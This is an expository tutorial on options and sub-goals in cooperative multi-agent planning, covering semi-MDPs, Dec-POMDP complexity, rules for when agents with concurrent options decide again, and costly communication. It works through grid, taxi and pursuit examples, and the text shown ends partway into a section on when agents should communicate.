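# Options and Sub-goals in Multi-agent Planning: Coordinating Agents through Extended Actions

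## What are options, and what changes when several agents use them?

An option is a course of action that an agent chooses in a single decision and that runs for several time steps, such as "go to the loading bay" rather than "move one cell to the left". Options are used in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns to act from numerical rewards, and in planning under uncertainty, where it computes what to do from a model of its surroundings. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) gave options their usual definition in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. Their earlier papers had used names such as "macro-actions" for closely related structures, and "macro-action" is still the common term in work on teams.

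The teams considered here share a reward, so no agent can gain at another's expense and the difficulty is coordination. Amato, Konidaris and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling and Planning with Macro-Actions in Decentralized POMDPs*, give the example of warehouse robots that fetch boxes from depots. One robot can push a small box, but a large box needs two robots. A robot can drive to a depot without help, but which depot it should choose depends on what the other robots are doing.

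### One agent on a grid

Two agents on a grid of 10 by 10 cells must meet as soon as possible. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) illustrate their theory with a problem of this kind, which they call Meeting under Uncertainty, in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*. We start with the case where one agent stands still in a known cell while the other moves.

The moving agent's *state* is the cell it occupies, so there are 100 states. At each time step it takes one *primitive action*, an action that lasts exactly one step: up, down, left, right or stay. Suppose a move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. The *reward* is −1 for each step that begins with the agents in different cells and 0 for every other step. A *policy* assigns an action to each state, or a probability to each action in each state. The next state and the reward depend only on the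 current state and action, not on how the agent got there, so the problem is a *Markov decision process* (MDP).

A *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. The value of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards from there on:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = E\left[r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \cdots \mid s_t = s\right].$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$, a point lost ten steps from now counts about 0.6 as much as a point lost now. Other problems end after a fixed number of steps, called the *horizon*, and for these $\gamma$ is usually 1.

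The best achievable value, $V^*$, satisfies a Bellman equation, which ties the value of each state to the values of its neighbours:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \left[ r^a_s + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \right].$$

Here $r^a_s$ is the expected reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. A planner can solve the equation by value iteration, which starts with any guess for $V^*$, puts it into the right-hand side, uses the result as the new guess, and repeats until the values converge.

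### The three parts of an option

An option $o = \langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$ consists of an initiation set $I$, which contains the states where the option may start; a policy $\pi$, which selects primitive actions while the option runs; and a termination condition $\beta$, where $\beta(s)$ is the probability that the option stops on reaching state $s$. For the option "go to the north-east corner" in a grid, $I$ is the whole grid, $\pi$ follows a shortest path to the corner, which is the option's *sub-goal*, and $\beta$ is 1 in the corner and 0 everywhere else.

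Initiation sets are useful when a skill works only in some states. Sutton and colleagues describe a robot with a routine for docking at its battery charger. Its designer needs to define the routine only for states in which the charger is in sight, and can have the routine stop if the robot docks or leaves those states.

An option differs from a fixed list of moves because its policy responds to the state at every step, so an agent that slips tries again. Primitive actions are also options, with $\beta = 1$ everywhere, so one set can include both single steps and behaviors that take many steps. Designers may also let $\beta$ depend on everything that has happened since the option began. This allows them to set a time limit, which is impossible if $\beta$ depends only on the current state.

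### From MDP to semi-MDP

An agent with options picks one, follows it until it stops, and picks again. To plan this way it needs to know what each option leads to, in two quantities. The first is the expected discounted reward along the way, for an option that starts in $s$ and lasts a random number of steps $k$:

$$r^o_s = E\left[r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \cdots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k}\right].$$

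The other describes where the option ends, with late endings discounted:

$$p^o_{ss'} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \Pr(\text{stops in } s' \text{ after } k \text{ steps})\, \gamma^k.$$

Suppose an agent is four cells from its partner and has the option of walking there. One move in five fails, so the four successful moves it needs take five steps on average. With $\gamma = 0.95$, $r^o_s \approx -4.50$ and $p^o_{ss'} \approx 0.775$. If moves never failed, the values would be −3.71 and 0.815. The two values summarize the whole walk, including the uncertainty about its length, without describing the cells in between.

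The Bellman equation then keeps its shape, with options in the place of actions. For a given set of options $O$, of which $O_s$ can start in state $s$,

$$V^*_O(s) = \max_{o \in O_s} \left[ r^o_s + \sum_{s'} p^o_{ss'}\, V^*_O(s') \right].$$

No separate $\gamma$ appears because $p^o_{ss'}$ already contains it.

Sutton and colleagues state a general theorem that any MDP, together with a fixed set of options that run to completion, is a *semi-Markov decision process* (SMDP), a decision process in which the time between decisions varies. At a single time step, the agent's current cell does not fully determine its move, since in the same cell it goes north if it is heading for one corner and west if it is heading for another. But when the agent chooses an option, where that option will end, how long it will take and how much reward it will collect depend only on the option and the state in which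 it starts, which is all an SMDP requires. Established SMDP methods such as value iteration therefore still apply, and their convergence guarantees hold.

The same paper shows the gain on a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. Each of the eight options takes the agent from anywhere in a room to one of that room's two exits. With primitive actions, accurate values spread from the goal by one cell per round of value iteration, so most cells still had their starting value of zero after two rounds. With the hallway options, two rounds were enough for a complete and optimal policy. The goal in that test was in a hallway, which suits hallway options particularly well. When the experimenters moved it to the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could not fully solve the task. They had to add the primitive actions, but planning was still much faster than with primitive actions alone.

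### Several agents

When both agents move, the *joint state*, which is the state of the whole team and its environment, is the pair of cells that the agents occupy. Each agent's own cell is its *local state*. Two agents with 100 possible positions each have 100 × 100 = 10,000 joint states. Three have a million and four have 100 million, the size of the largest meeting problem that Amato and colleagues tackle. Joint actions multiply in the same way, so two agents with five primitive actions each have 25 joint actions and four have 625.

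The difficulty of the team's problem depends less on these numbers than on what each agent can see. If every agent sees the joint state, the problem is a *multi-agent MDP*. Boutilier proposed this model in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* as a general framework for cooperative planning. In this model, a planner can treat the team as one agent whose action is a tuple with one entry per member.

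Usually the agents see less than that. In a *decentralised partially observable MDP* (Dec-POMDP), the next state and the shared reward depend on everyone's actions, but each agent receives only its own observations and must choose its actions from that history. A solution is a joint policy, which consists of one local policy for each agent. The planner may compute these policies together beforehand, but each agent executes its own separately. A *Dec-MDP* is the special case in which the agents' observations, if pooled, would determine the joint state. The meeting problem is a Dec-MDP when each agent sees only its own coordinates, because the two pairs of coordinates make up the joint state, though neither agent knows both. If there is also rough terrain that slows the agents and that neither can sense, the problem is still a Dec-POMDP but no longer a Dec-MDP.

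One further property matters a great deal. A problem has *transition independence* if one agent's actions do not affect how another agent's local state changes. For two agents,

$$P(s_1', s_2' \mid s_1, s_2, a_1, a_2) = P_1(s_1' \mid s_1, a_1)\, P_2(s_2' \mid s_2, a_2),$$

and *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search* (2012) extends the product to any number of agents. Agents that can share a cell and walk past each other satisfy it. It fails in a variant by Goldman and Zilberstein where robots can shove obstacles, since two robots pushing the same obstacle from opposite sides affect each other's movement. Observations can be independent in the same sense. That fails if one robot carries a flashlight that changes what the other can see.

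Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs*, point out that a shared reward can still link the agents' problems even when they have this kind of independence. For example, two agents may each walk flawlessly to a corner, but the team receives no reward if they choose different corners. Each agent can solve its own MDP and ignore the others only when the reward is also a sum of individual rewards.

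### How hard the problem is

Complexity theory treats planning as a yes-or-no question of whether some policy earns at least a given amount. Problems in the class P can be solved in time that grows polynomially with the size of the input. For problems in NP, a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, though finding one may take far longer. Problems in PSPACE can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. NEXP is a much larger class that allows solutions to be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

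| Problem, over a finite horizon | What each agent observes | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| MDP | The state (one agent) | P-complete |
| Partially observable MDP | An incomplete signal (one agent) | PSPACE-complete |
| Multi-agent MDP | The joint state | P-complete |
| Dec-MDP with independent transitions and observations | Its own local state | NP-complete |
| Dec-MDP | Its own part; the parts together determine the joint state | NEXP-complete |
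| Dec-POMDP | Its own part; the joint state may stay hidden from all | NEXP-complete |

In the entry for the multi-agent MDP, "polynomial" means polynomial in the number of joint states, which grows exponentially with the number of agents.

Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved the two NEXP results in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*. The results hold for two or more agents when the horizon is shorter than the number of states. The proof starts from the puzzle of covering a huge square board with tiles so that neighbouring tiles always match. It turns this puzzle into a team problem in which two agents each learn one random position on the board, but not each other's, and must name a tile for their own position. The team avoids a penalty only if the two tiles could belong to a single valid tiling. Since the agents cannot communicate, they can be sure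 of avoiding the penalty only by agreeing on a tiling of the whole board in advance, and the board may have exponentially more squares than the problem's description has symbols.

P and NEXP are provably different, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the general problem. Goldman and Zilberstein cite a result by Rabinovich and colleagues that even approximating the optimum of a Dec-MDP is a NEXP problem. These results apply to the worst case, and particular problems may be much easier.

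A single agent with poor sensors can condense its history into a *belief state*, a probability for each possible state of the world, and remember only that. An agent in a team can't compute the team's belief state because it doesn't have the other agents' histories. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the lack of a common belief state as the reason complexity jumps from PSPACE to NEXP.

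Goldman and Zilberstein proved that in a Dec-MDP with independent transitions and observations, an agent needs to know only its current local state and the time, not its whole history. On the 10 by 10 grid with a horizon of 20 steps, such a policy is a table of 2,000 entries. A policy based on whole histories could need more than a million, because each of the 20 moves may succeed or fail. The smaller policies reduce the problem's complexity to NP-complete. Goldman and Zilberstein proved this only for Dec-MDPs and left open whether the same independence makes Dec-POMDPs any easier. If an independent Dec-MDP also has a single meeting place and every move has the same cost, the problem is in P, because each agent takes its own quickest route.

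### What options promise a team, and what they complicate

That last case suggests why options appeal to people who plan for teams. Once the agents have settled on a meeting place, each can get there without coordinating with the others.

One hope is that options will leave agents with fewer decisions to make. Over 20 steps, two agents with five primitive actions each have $25^{20}$, or about $10^{28}$, joint sequences of actions, even ignoring how they should react to what they observe. If each agent instead has two options, one for each of two agreed corners, and each option takes about ten steps, then each agent decides about twice and there are 16 joint sequences. *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of hierarchical reinforcement learning by Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), also lists a shorter effective planning horizon among the benefits of extended actions for a single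 agent.

The other hope is that agents will need to coordinate only at decision points. Amato and colleagues base their model on options that each agent can carry out using its own information. For example, a robot on a security patrol needs only local information to reach a waypoint, but must reason about all the other robots when choosing the next one. A *joint option*, which is a set of options that the agents run at the same time, one for each agent, thus limits the difficult reasoning about other agents to a few decision points.

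A team's options rarely end together. Suppose one agent starts 4 cells from the agreed corner and the other starts 12 cells away. They need 5 and 15 steps on average, so the nearer agent can usually choose again while its partner is still walking. The theorem for a single agent relied on a definite moment when one option ends and the agent chooses the next. A team has no such moment unless a rule defines it. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with Concurrent Temporally Extended Actions* (Rohanimanesh and Mahadevan, 2013) gives one rule in which the first option to finish interrupts the rest, and another in which the team waits for the last option to finish.

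The agent in the corner also doesn't know how far its partner has got. It cannot see whether the partner has slipped, and unless the two agreed on a corner beforehand, it may not know where the partner is heading. If it knows its partner's option, starting cell and chance of slipping, it can calculate that the partner has a 0.65 probability of arriving within 15 steps and a 0.99 probability of arriving within 20. In Amato and colleagues' model, agents must be able to infer each other's likely progress from known option policies in order to coordinate. This inference gets harder with every further choice the partner makes out of sight.

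### Two standards of optimality

A team restricted to options may be unable to follow the best policy. Amato and colleagues call a policy *hierarchically optimal* if it is the best that the given options can produce, and *globally optimal* if it is the best that the underlying problem allows, including policies built from primitive actions. Hence $V^*_O(s) \le V^*(s)$ for every state. In a Dec-POMDP, a globally optimal policy is the best decentralised policy given what the agents can observe, so it may earn less than the best policy for a team that could see the joint state.

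The two standards can easily lead to different results. Suppose the agents are near the middle of the grid with one empty cell between them. They can meet if each takes one step toward the other. But if their only options lead to the four corners, one of them must walk at least nine cells, even if they choose the best corner.

Optimising each subtask separately can reduce performance further. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* defines a third standard, recursive optimality, in which each subtask's policy is best for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks below it. A recursively optimal policy need not be hierarchically optimal. For example, an agent told to leave a room as fast as possible will take the nearest door, even when the far door leads more directly to its partner.

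If the set of options includes every primitive action and the agents can observe as much as before, there is no gap between hierarchical and global optimality. Amato and colleagues note that this typically makes little sense, because planning is then at least as hard as in the original problem. How much value is lost with a smaller set depends on which options it contains and how often the agents may reconsider.

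## When agents' actions last different lengths of time, when does the team decide again?

How often a team can reconsider depends on what happens when one agent's option ends before its partner's. In *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan (2004) compare three rules, using two robots that carry trash from two cans to a central dump. Suppose robot A has just delivered its load while robot B is still driving to its can. Under the "any" rule, the team decides again as soon as any option ends, so B interrupts its trip and both robots choose again, though B may well choose the same can. Under the "all" rule, A waits until B has delivered its load. Under the "continue" rule, A chooses its next job immediately while B continues its trip.

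Ghavamzadeh and Mahadevan call the "any" and "all" rules synchronous because every agent chooses at every decision point. They point out that these rules need a central mechanism to synchronise the agents. The "continue" rule is asynchronous and needs no such mechanism, so they use it for their decentralised learning method. But an agent that chooses alone still needs some idea of what its teammates are doing.

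### The three rules in numbers

Suppose two agents run options that end independently, one with probability 0.2 at each step and the other with probability 0.5. The first option lasts 5 steps on average and the second lasts 2.

If two agents' options end independently with probabilities 0.2 and 0.5 at each step, they last 5 and 2 steps on average. The chance that at least one ends at a given step is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, so under "any" the team decides again after 1/0.6 = 1.67 steps on average. Under "all", the team decides again when the last option ends. The shorter and longer durations add up to the sum of the two options' durations, so the longer one averages 5 + 2 − 1.67 = 5.33 steps. The agent with the slow option therefore waits 0.33 steps on average, and the agent with the fast option waits 3.33.

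The table extends this to a long run in which each agent's next option has the same chance of ending as its last.

| Rule | Average steps between decision points | Individual choices per 100 steps | Steps spent waiting per 100 steps, both agents together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1.67 | 120 | 0 |
| All | 5.33 | 38 | 69 |
| Continue | 1.67 | 70 | 0 |

Under "all", the agents idle for about a third of their combined 200 steps. Under "any", they never idle, but the slow option is cut short at two out of three decision points, and its agent has to choose again each time.

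Larger teams make both problems worse. With ten agents whose options each end with probability 0.2 per step, a team using "any" decides every 1.12 steps on average, almost as often as if it chose primitive actions. A team using "all" decides every 13.6 steps on average, although a typical option lasts only 5. Even so, the "any" rule has remained in use. In *Option-Critic in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, Chakravorty, Ward and colleagues (2019) define a joint option that ends when any of its components ends, and compute its probability of continuing as the product of the agents' separate probabilities of continuing.

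### The concurrent options model

Rohanimanesh and Mahadevan presented a formal model of the "any" and "all" rules in 2001. An option's policy may depend on many state variables, but the option changes only some of them. Two options are *coherent* if they change no variable in common. In a factory, "deliver a part" and "load a part" both move the robot, so they cannot run together. An inventory process that changes only whether a part is ready can run alongside either. The planner sorts options into classes so that options from different classes are always coherent, and a joint option contains at most one option from each class. On the meeting grid, each agent's options form one class, because they change only that agent's cell.

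Coherence is a weaker condition than transition independence. If one agent can go through a door only while its partner holds the key, the agents' movements are not independent, but their options are still coherent as long as only the partner's options affect the key.

To plan with joint options, we need the probability that a joint option $\vec{o}$ that starts in joint state $s$ ends in $s'$ after exactly $k$ steps. Let $\xi(s,s',k)$ be the probability that the team reaches $s'$ after $k$ steps without any option having ended earlier. For a single step, coherence makes this a product with one factor for each option. For more steps, the planner chains single steps together and multiplies by the probability that no option ends in between. Under "any",

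$$P^{\vec{o}}_{\text{any}}(s,s',k) = \xi(s,s',k)\left[1 - \prod_{i}\bigl(1-\beta_i(s')\bigr)\right],$$

where the bracket is the probability that at least one option ends in $s'$.

The formula for "all" is longer because the options may end in any order:

$$P^{\vec{o}}_{\text{all}}(s,s',k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{\vec{u}}\sum_{x}\xi(s,x,i)\prod_{o\in\vec{u}}\beta_o(x)\prod_{o\notin\vec{u}}\bigl(1-\beta_o(x)\bigr)\,P^{\vec{o}-\vec{u}}_{\text{all}}(x,s',k-i).$$

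Here $i$ is the first step at which any option ends, and $\vec{u}$ and $x$ are the group of options that end at that step and the joint state at that step. The last factor applies the same formula to the options still running, and it drops out once every option has ended. The version that Rohanimanesh and Mahadevan print lacks the factors $1-\beta_o(x)$ for the options that keep running. Without these factors, the probabilities in the example with 0.2 and 0.5 add to more than 1.

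Multiplying by $\gamma^k$ and summing over $k$ gives the same kind of discounted prediction as for a single option. Rohanimanesh and Mahadevan conclude that an MDP with a set of concurrent options is an SMDP whose actions are the joint options. The standard SMDP methods therefore apply to the team.

Their proof assumes that the options are coherent and that each option is Markov, meaning that its policy and its chance of stopping depend only on the current state. They call the Markov restriction necessary, and give the example of an agent that circles a room twice before leaving. Anyone starting a second option alongside this one would have to know how many laps the agent has completed.

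That seems stricter than the theorem requires. The formula for "all" needs Markov options because it treats the options still running in $x$ as if they had just started there. But under both "any" and "all", the options in a joint option start at the same moment, so the joint option is one option of the team's MDP. The single-agent theorem of Sutton and colleagues covers such an option even if it depends on how many laps an agent has completed. The problem with the circling agent arises under "continue", where a new option can start while an old one is still running.

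The theorem also assumes that a single decision-maker can choose for every agent. Rohanimanesh (2006), in *Concurrent Decision Making in Markov Decision Processes*, explicitly assumes a central controller that starts and monitors every activity. This assumption suits a multi-agent MDP, in which every agent sees the joint state. Teams with only local observations need other methods, which evaluate policies in which agents decide at different times.

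### Locked rooms

Rohanimanesh and Mahadevan tested the model on the four-room grid with a locked door in each hallway. A single agent did two things at once, walking and handling a key, so the test concerns concurrency more than teamwork. Picking up the key took six steps. While holding the key, the agent dropped it with probability 0.3 at each step, and a dropped key took longer to pick up. The agent therefore did best if the key became ready just as the agent reached a door. It had at most nine joint options in any cell, lost one point per step, and learned by trying joint options and updating their estimated values.

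When the agent could run only one option at a time, it learned to walk to the door and wait there for six steps while it picked up the key. With concurrent options, it learned to start picking up the key on the way. Both rules led to shorter trips than running one option at a time, and "all" led to the shortest. Rohanimanesh and Mahadevan suggested that "all" allows less parallelism and so makes the outcomes less random during learning.

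A second experiment, in Rohanimanesh and Mahadevan's *Learning to Take Concurrent Actions*, ranked the rules differently. Each door had two locks, so the agent had to hold two keys at once, and the keys took different amounts of time to pick up. With 104 positions, 11 states for one key and 7 for the other, the problem had about 8,000 joint states. Over 500,000 trials, all three rules again beat running one option at a time, but now "any" and "continue" both beat "all". "Continue" learned faster, but "any" finished slightly ahead. Both papers present these results as learning curves without stating final averages, so they show how the rules rank but not the size of the gains. Learning was also slow, and Rohanimanesh notes that even this small grid took hundreds of thousands of iterations.

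### Which rule allows the best policy?

Rohanimanesh and Mahadevan also proved a ranking. If $V_{\text{seq}}$ is the value of the best policy that runs one option at a time, and the other terms are the values of the best policies under each rule, then in every state

$$V_{\text{seq}} \le V_{\text{all}} \le V_{\text{continue}} \le V_{\text{any}}.$$

The argument is that each rule can imitate the one to its left. A policy under "all" can run one option at a time by choosing joint options with a single member. A policy under "continue" can imitate "all" by starting nothing new until every option has ended. A policy under "any" can imitate "continue" by choosing the interrupted options again. On the meeting grid, an agent heading for a corner loses nothing if its partner's arrival forces it to choose again, because it can choose the same corner and keep walking.

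The last step fails if an agent can't resume what it was doing. Suppose a robot has an option for lifting a box that can start only when the box is on the floor. If a teammate finishes its own option while the box is at waist height, the "any" rule makes the robot stop lifting, and it cannot choose that option again. The "continue" rule would let it finish. A penalty for switching options would cause a similar problem for "any". The ranking depends on agents being able to resume interrupted options without a penalty, and "any" also depends on every agent learning immediately that a teammate has finished.

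In the first locked-rooms experiment, "all" did better than "any". This is consistent with the ranking, which compares the best policies that exist under each rule, while the experiment compares the policies an agent had found after a limited number of trials. More frequent decisions allow better policies but can make them harder to learn. In the second experiment, "continue" did nearly as well as "any" and was faster to learn, so it seems a sensible compromise even for a team with a central controller.

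### Why "continue" needs a larger state

Suppose agent A has reached the north-east corner of the meeting grid and must choose its next option while agent B is in the middle. A should stay where it is if B is heading for the north-east corner, but set off for the south-west corner if B is heading there. The joint state consists only of the two agents' cells, so it is the same in both cases. A policy based only on the joint state would have to make the same choice in both and would be wrong in one of them.

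Under "any" and "all" this cannot happen, because no option is still running when the team chooses. For "continue", Rohanimanesh and Mahadevan define the policy over pairs $(s,h)$, where $s$ is the state and $h$ is the set of options still running. With four corner options per agent, A faces 4 × 10,000 = 40,000 situations instead of 10,000.

If options are not Markov, the state must also include how long each one has been running. Mausam and Weld (2008), in *Planning with Durative Actions in Stochastic Domains*, build such a state from the ordinary state variables and a list of the actions in progress, with the time since each began. If B's four options each lasted exactly ten steps, A would face up to 400,000 situations.

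Mausam and Weld illustrate the benefit of this larger state with an example in which one action takes 5 time units and another takes 1 unit and fails one time in ten. Suppose the short action fails four times before it succeeds, which would be an unlucky run. A planner that waits for all actions to end before starting new ones makes one attempt at the short action in the first 5 units and the other four attempts in the next 4, for a total of 9 units. A planner that can start new actions while others are running fits all five attempts into the first 5 units.

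They also examine whether a team ever needs to decide again before any running action ends. If durations are fixed, effects appear only on completion, and running actions do not interfere with one another, the team loses nothing by waiting for an action to end before starting new ones. Waiting can be worse when durations are uncertain. In their counterexample, an action takes either 2 or 9 units of time. If it has not finished after 2 units, the planner knows it will take 7 more, and the best response is to start a different plan immediately. None of the three rules lets the team decide then, because no action has ended. The problem does not arise with constant ending probabilities such as 0.2 and 0.5, because the expected time remaining is the same however long the option has already run.

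### Learning when to stop

Another approach is to let each agent learn when to abandon its option. Han, Böhmer and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-agent Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Termination*, consider taxis that announce which option they are following so that the others can head elsewhere. A taxi that must complete its option keeps driving toward a passenger even after another taxi has reached them. It could instead reconsider at every step and switch whenever another option looks better. This usually helps a single agent with imperfect options, but in a team it makes the announcements unreliable.

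The unreliability comes from a one-step delay. Each agent values its options given the joint state and the options its teammates announced at the previous step. The agent can rely on these values as long as no teammate switches options at the current step. The more often agents switch, the more often they choose based on outdated information.

Han and colleagues therefore put a price $\delta$ on stopping. They add a special option $T$, "terminate", to each agent's choices. Write $q$ for the teammates' last announced options. The value of following option $o$ is

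$$Q(s,q,o) = E\left[r + \gamma \max\{Q(s',q',o),\; Q(s',q',T)\}\right],$$

and the value of stopping is

$$Q(s,q,T) = \max_{o'} Q(s,q,o') - \delta.$$

An agent thus switches only if the best alternative beats its current option by more than $\delta$. On the meeting grid, where each step subtracts one point, an agent with $\delta = 1$ would turn round only if it expected to save more than about one step.

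They compared this *dynamic termination* with agents that always completed their options and with "greedy" agents that switched whenever another option looked better. In the taxi task, agents earned a point for reaching a passenger. In the pursuit task, several agents had to surround a prey, and each one that took part earned a point. Agents were therefore rewarded individually, unlike the teams considered so far. The rewards in the table are for $\delta = 0.1$.

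| Measure | Complete every option | Greedy | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched one step after a new passenger appeared (one taxi) | 3% | 77% | 63% |
| Average steps until the switch (one taxi) | 6.86 | 1.15 | 1.61 |
| Chance of changing option, passenger nearby (several taxis) | 10.9% | 57.9% | 28.1% |
| Chance of changing option, passenger far away (several taxis) | 9.5% | 52.8% | 16.8% |
| Average reward, 10 taxis and 20 passengers | 0.52 | 12.39 | 15.29 |
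| Average reward, 10 pursuers and 10 prey, two needed per capture | −1.42 | 4.65 | 12.50 |

The dynamic agents reacted to a new passenger almost as quickly as the greedy ones, but switched options far less often when passengers were far away. The penalty for stopping made the difference, since the same design without it ($\delta = 0$) earned only 11.81 and 5.38 in the last two tests.

Agents that completed every option did poorly partly because of the options they had. Each option led to a landmark three cells away, so an agent had to switch midway to reach a passenger anywhere else. In a pursuit task that required less precision and needed three agents for each capture, the agents that completed every option earned 5.20, not far below the greedy agents' 6.40. The dynamic agents earned 10.38.

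Han and colleagues attribute the advantage of dynamic termination to predictability, but their taxi results point to another cause as well. They also trained control agents that received no announcements. In the test with 10 taxis, the penalty for stopping raised these agents' reward from 9.06 to 12.02, about as much as it helped agents that did receive announcements. Much of the benefit in that test must therefore come from something other than reliable announcements, perhaps from less switching between passengers. Predictability better explains the pursuit results, where agents without announcements failed with or without the penalty.

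*Emergency action termination for immediate reaction in hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2022) develops a related idea for a single agent, with a method that monitors higher-level actions and can end them early after unpredictable events. A single agent can abandon a plan without the penalty that $\delta$ represents, because it has no teammates to confuse. The taxis and pursuers could announce every switch without a communication penalty. If sending messages does carry a penalty, a team must also decide whether a change of plan is worth announcing.

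## How can agents with local goals coordinate if communication is possible but costly?

The taxis and pursuers could announce a change of plan without penalty. Suppose instead that communicating reduces the reward. Two agents on the meeting grid start in opposite corners, 18 cells apart, and agree to meet halfway. Each move succeeds with probability 0.2. Later, agent A is waiting at the meeting cell and agent B still has 7 cells to go. If they keep to the agreement, B needs another 35 steps on average. If they exchange positions and choose a new cell, 3 cells from A and 4 from B, they need about 22.5. With a reward of −1 per step, the exchange raises their expected total reward if its penalty is less than 12.5 points. But A doesn't know where B is, so it must decide whether to send a message without knowing how many steps the message would save.

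*Communication in Multi-agent Markov Decision Processes* (Xuan, Lesser and Zilberstein, 2000) gives an early model in which an agent chooses whether to use costly communication to learn another agent's local state. Goldman and Zilberstein combine this idea with options in *communication-based decomposition*, which splits the team's problem into single-agent problems that last from one exchange of messages to the next.

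### The model

The formal model is a *decentralised semi-Markov decision process with direct communication* (Dec-SMDP-Com). It starts from a Dec-MDP with independent transitions and observations and a finite horizon $T$, and adds a set of messages $\Sigma$ and a price $C$ for each exchange. On the grid, a message is the sender's current cell. An option for agent $i$ is

$$o_i = \langle \pi_i : S_i \times \{0,\dots,T\} \to A_i \cup \Sigma,\; I_i \subseteq S_i \rangle.$$

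Given the agent's local state and the time, the policy $\pi_i$ either selects a primitive action or sends a message. An option ends with a message or at the horizon, so there is no separate termination condition $\beta$.

A message from either agent ends both agents' options. Communication is two-way, so when A reports its cell, it also learns B's. Both agents then know the joint state. The team incurs the communication cost $C$ once per exchange. Goldman and Zilberstein also describe one-way communication, where each sender incurs the cost, but they don't use it in this model.

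These rules amount to the "any" rule with a message in place of a central mechanism. Reaching a sub-goal doesn't by itself interrupt an agent's partner, but sending a message does, even if the sender is still walking.

Two more components describe what happens between exchanges. The function $P^N$ gives the probability that the next exchange comes after exactly $N$ steps and finds the team in joint state $s'=(s_1',s_2')$. Let $P_i^N$ be the probability that agent $i$ sends its first message at that moment, in local state $s_i'$. Let $\bar P_i^N$ be the probability that it is in $s_i'$ at that moment and has sent nothing earlier, whether or not it sends something now. Since the agents move independently,

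$$P^N = P_1^N \bar P_2^N + \bar P_1^N P_2^N - P_1^N P_2^N.$$

The last term corrects for double-counting the case where both agents send at once. $R^N$ gives the expected reward over those $N$ steps, minus a penalty for communicating. If the options end only because the run has reached its horizon, the team incurs no penalty.

A solution, which Goldman and Zilberstein call a *mechanism*, maps each joint state and time to a pair of options. Both agents hold the same mapping, so once they have exchanged positions, each knows which option the other will follow. Unlike the taxis, they don't need to announce their intentions.

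### Why the team's problem becomes a multi-agent MDP

Goldman and Zilberstein prove that a Dec-SMDP-Com is equivalent to a multi-agent MDP. Agents choose options only at the start and after communicating, when they all know the joint state. The planner can therefore keep the same agents and joint states, treat each pair of options as a joint action, and use $P^N$ and $R^N$ as the transition probabilities and rewards. The mapping also depends on the time, so it can handle options of different lengths. Conversely, a multi-agent MDP is a special case of a Dec-SMDP-Com in which every option consists of one primitive action followed by a message.

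Planning in a multi-agent MDP takes time polynomial in the size of the input, but the input here includes every option the agents might follow. Goldman and Zilberstein propose three algorithms that differ in how much they restrict those options.

### Searching every option

The most general algorithm allows any option built from primitive actions and messages. Each option is a tree that branches on the outcomes of the agent's actions, and every branch ends with a message. For each joint state, the algorithm grows pairs of trees, one for each agent, level by level. It scores an unfinished pair as if the agents would learn the joint state at no cost wherever a branch is still open. This score is optimistic, so the algorithm can safely discard any pair whose score doesn't beat the best value found so far. Goldman and Zilberstein prove that each round finds an improvement unless the mechanism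 is already optimal.

They also show that the search is infeasible in practice. In their meeting problem, each agent has 100 possible locations and six choices at each step: four moves, staying put and communicating. One iteration may add $36^{100^{(T-1)}}$ nodes to the search. With a horizon of just three steps, that number has more than 15,000 digits.

This search is harder than the NP-complete problem it is meant to approximate, because the trees let an agent's action depend on its whole route to a cell. Under the model's own definition of an option, the action can depend only on the cell and the time, which leaves at most $36^{100T}$ pairs. That is far fewer for long horizons, but still about $10^{1556}$ when $T=10$.

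### Choosing local goals and a working period

A more practical algorithm uses *goal-oriented options*, local policies that each take one agent to a given local goal. The designer supplies the possible goals, such as the cells of the grid. For every joint state and time, the algorithm chooses a goal for each agent and a working period $k$. The agents head for their goals for $k$ steps, tell each other their positions even if neither has arrived, and look up their next goals and working period.

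Before the main loop, each agent solves its own MDP to find its best route to every local goal. The algorithm then proceeds as follows.

1. Assign an arbitrary pair of goals and a period to every joint state and time.
2. Compute the value of this assignment, working backwards from the horizon.
3. Starting with $k=1$, try every pair of goals for every joint state and time. The value of a choice is the expected reward over $k$ steps, less the price of an exchange, plus the expected value of the joint state where the exchange finds the agents. If this beats the current assignment, replace it.
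4. Increase $k$ by one and repeat step 3 until $k$ reaches the horizon.
5. If no assignment changed, stop. Otherwise return to step 2.

Goldman and Zilberstein prove that the loop converges to the best choice of goals and periods. They give its running time as $O(T^2|S||\hat G|)$, where $T$ is the horizon, $|S|$ is the number of joint states and $|\hat G|$ measures the choice of goals. This is polynomial in the number of joint states but can still be large. The 10 by 10 grid has 10,000 joint states, and 10,000 pairs of goals if every cell can be a goal. With a horizon of 20, one pass then needs about 20 billion evaluations. That falls to about 2 million if the only possible goal in each joint state is the cell midway between the agents.

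The result is optimal only among plans of this form. The agents fix $k$ when they exchange positions, so an agent that then slips ten times in a row can't contact its partner early. The guarantee also assumes independent transitions, although Goldman and Zilberstein bound the loss for agents whose goals interfere.

### Choosing only when to communicate

Sometimes the designer already knows what the agents should do between exchanges. On the grid, a natural rule is to head for the cell midway between their last known positions. The planner then only has to choose when they should communicate.

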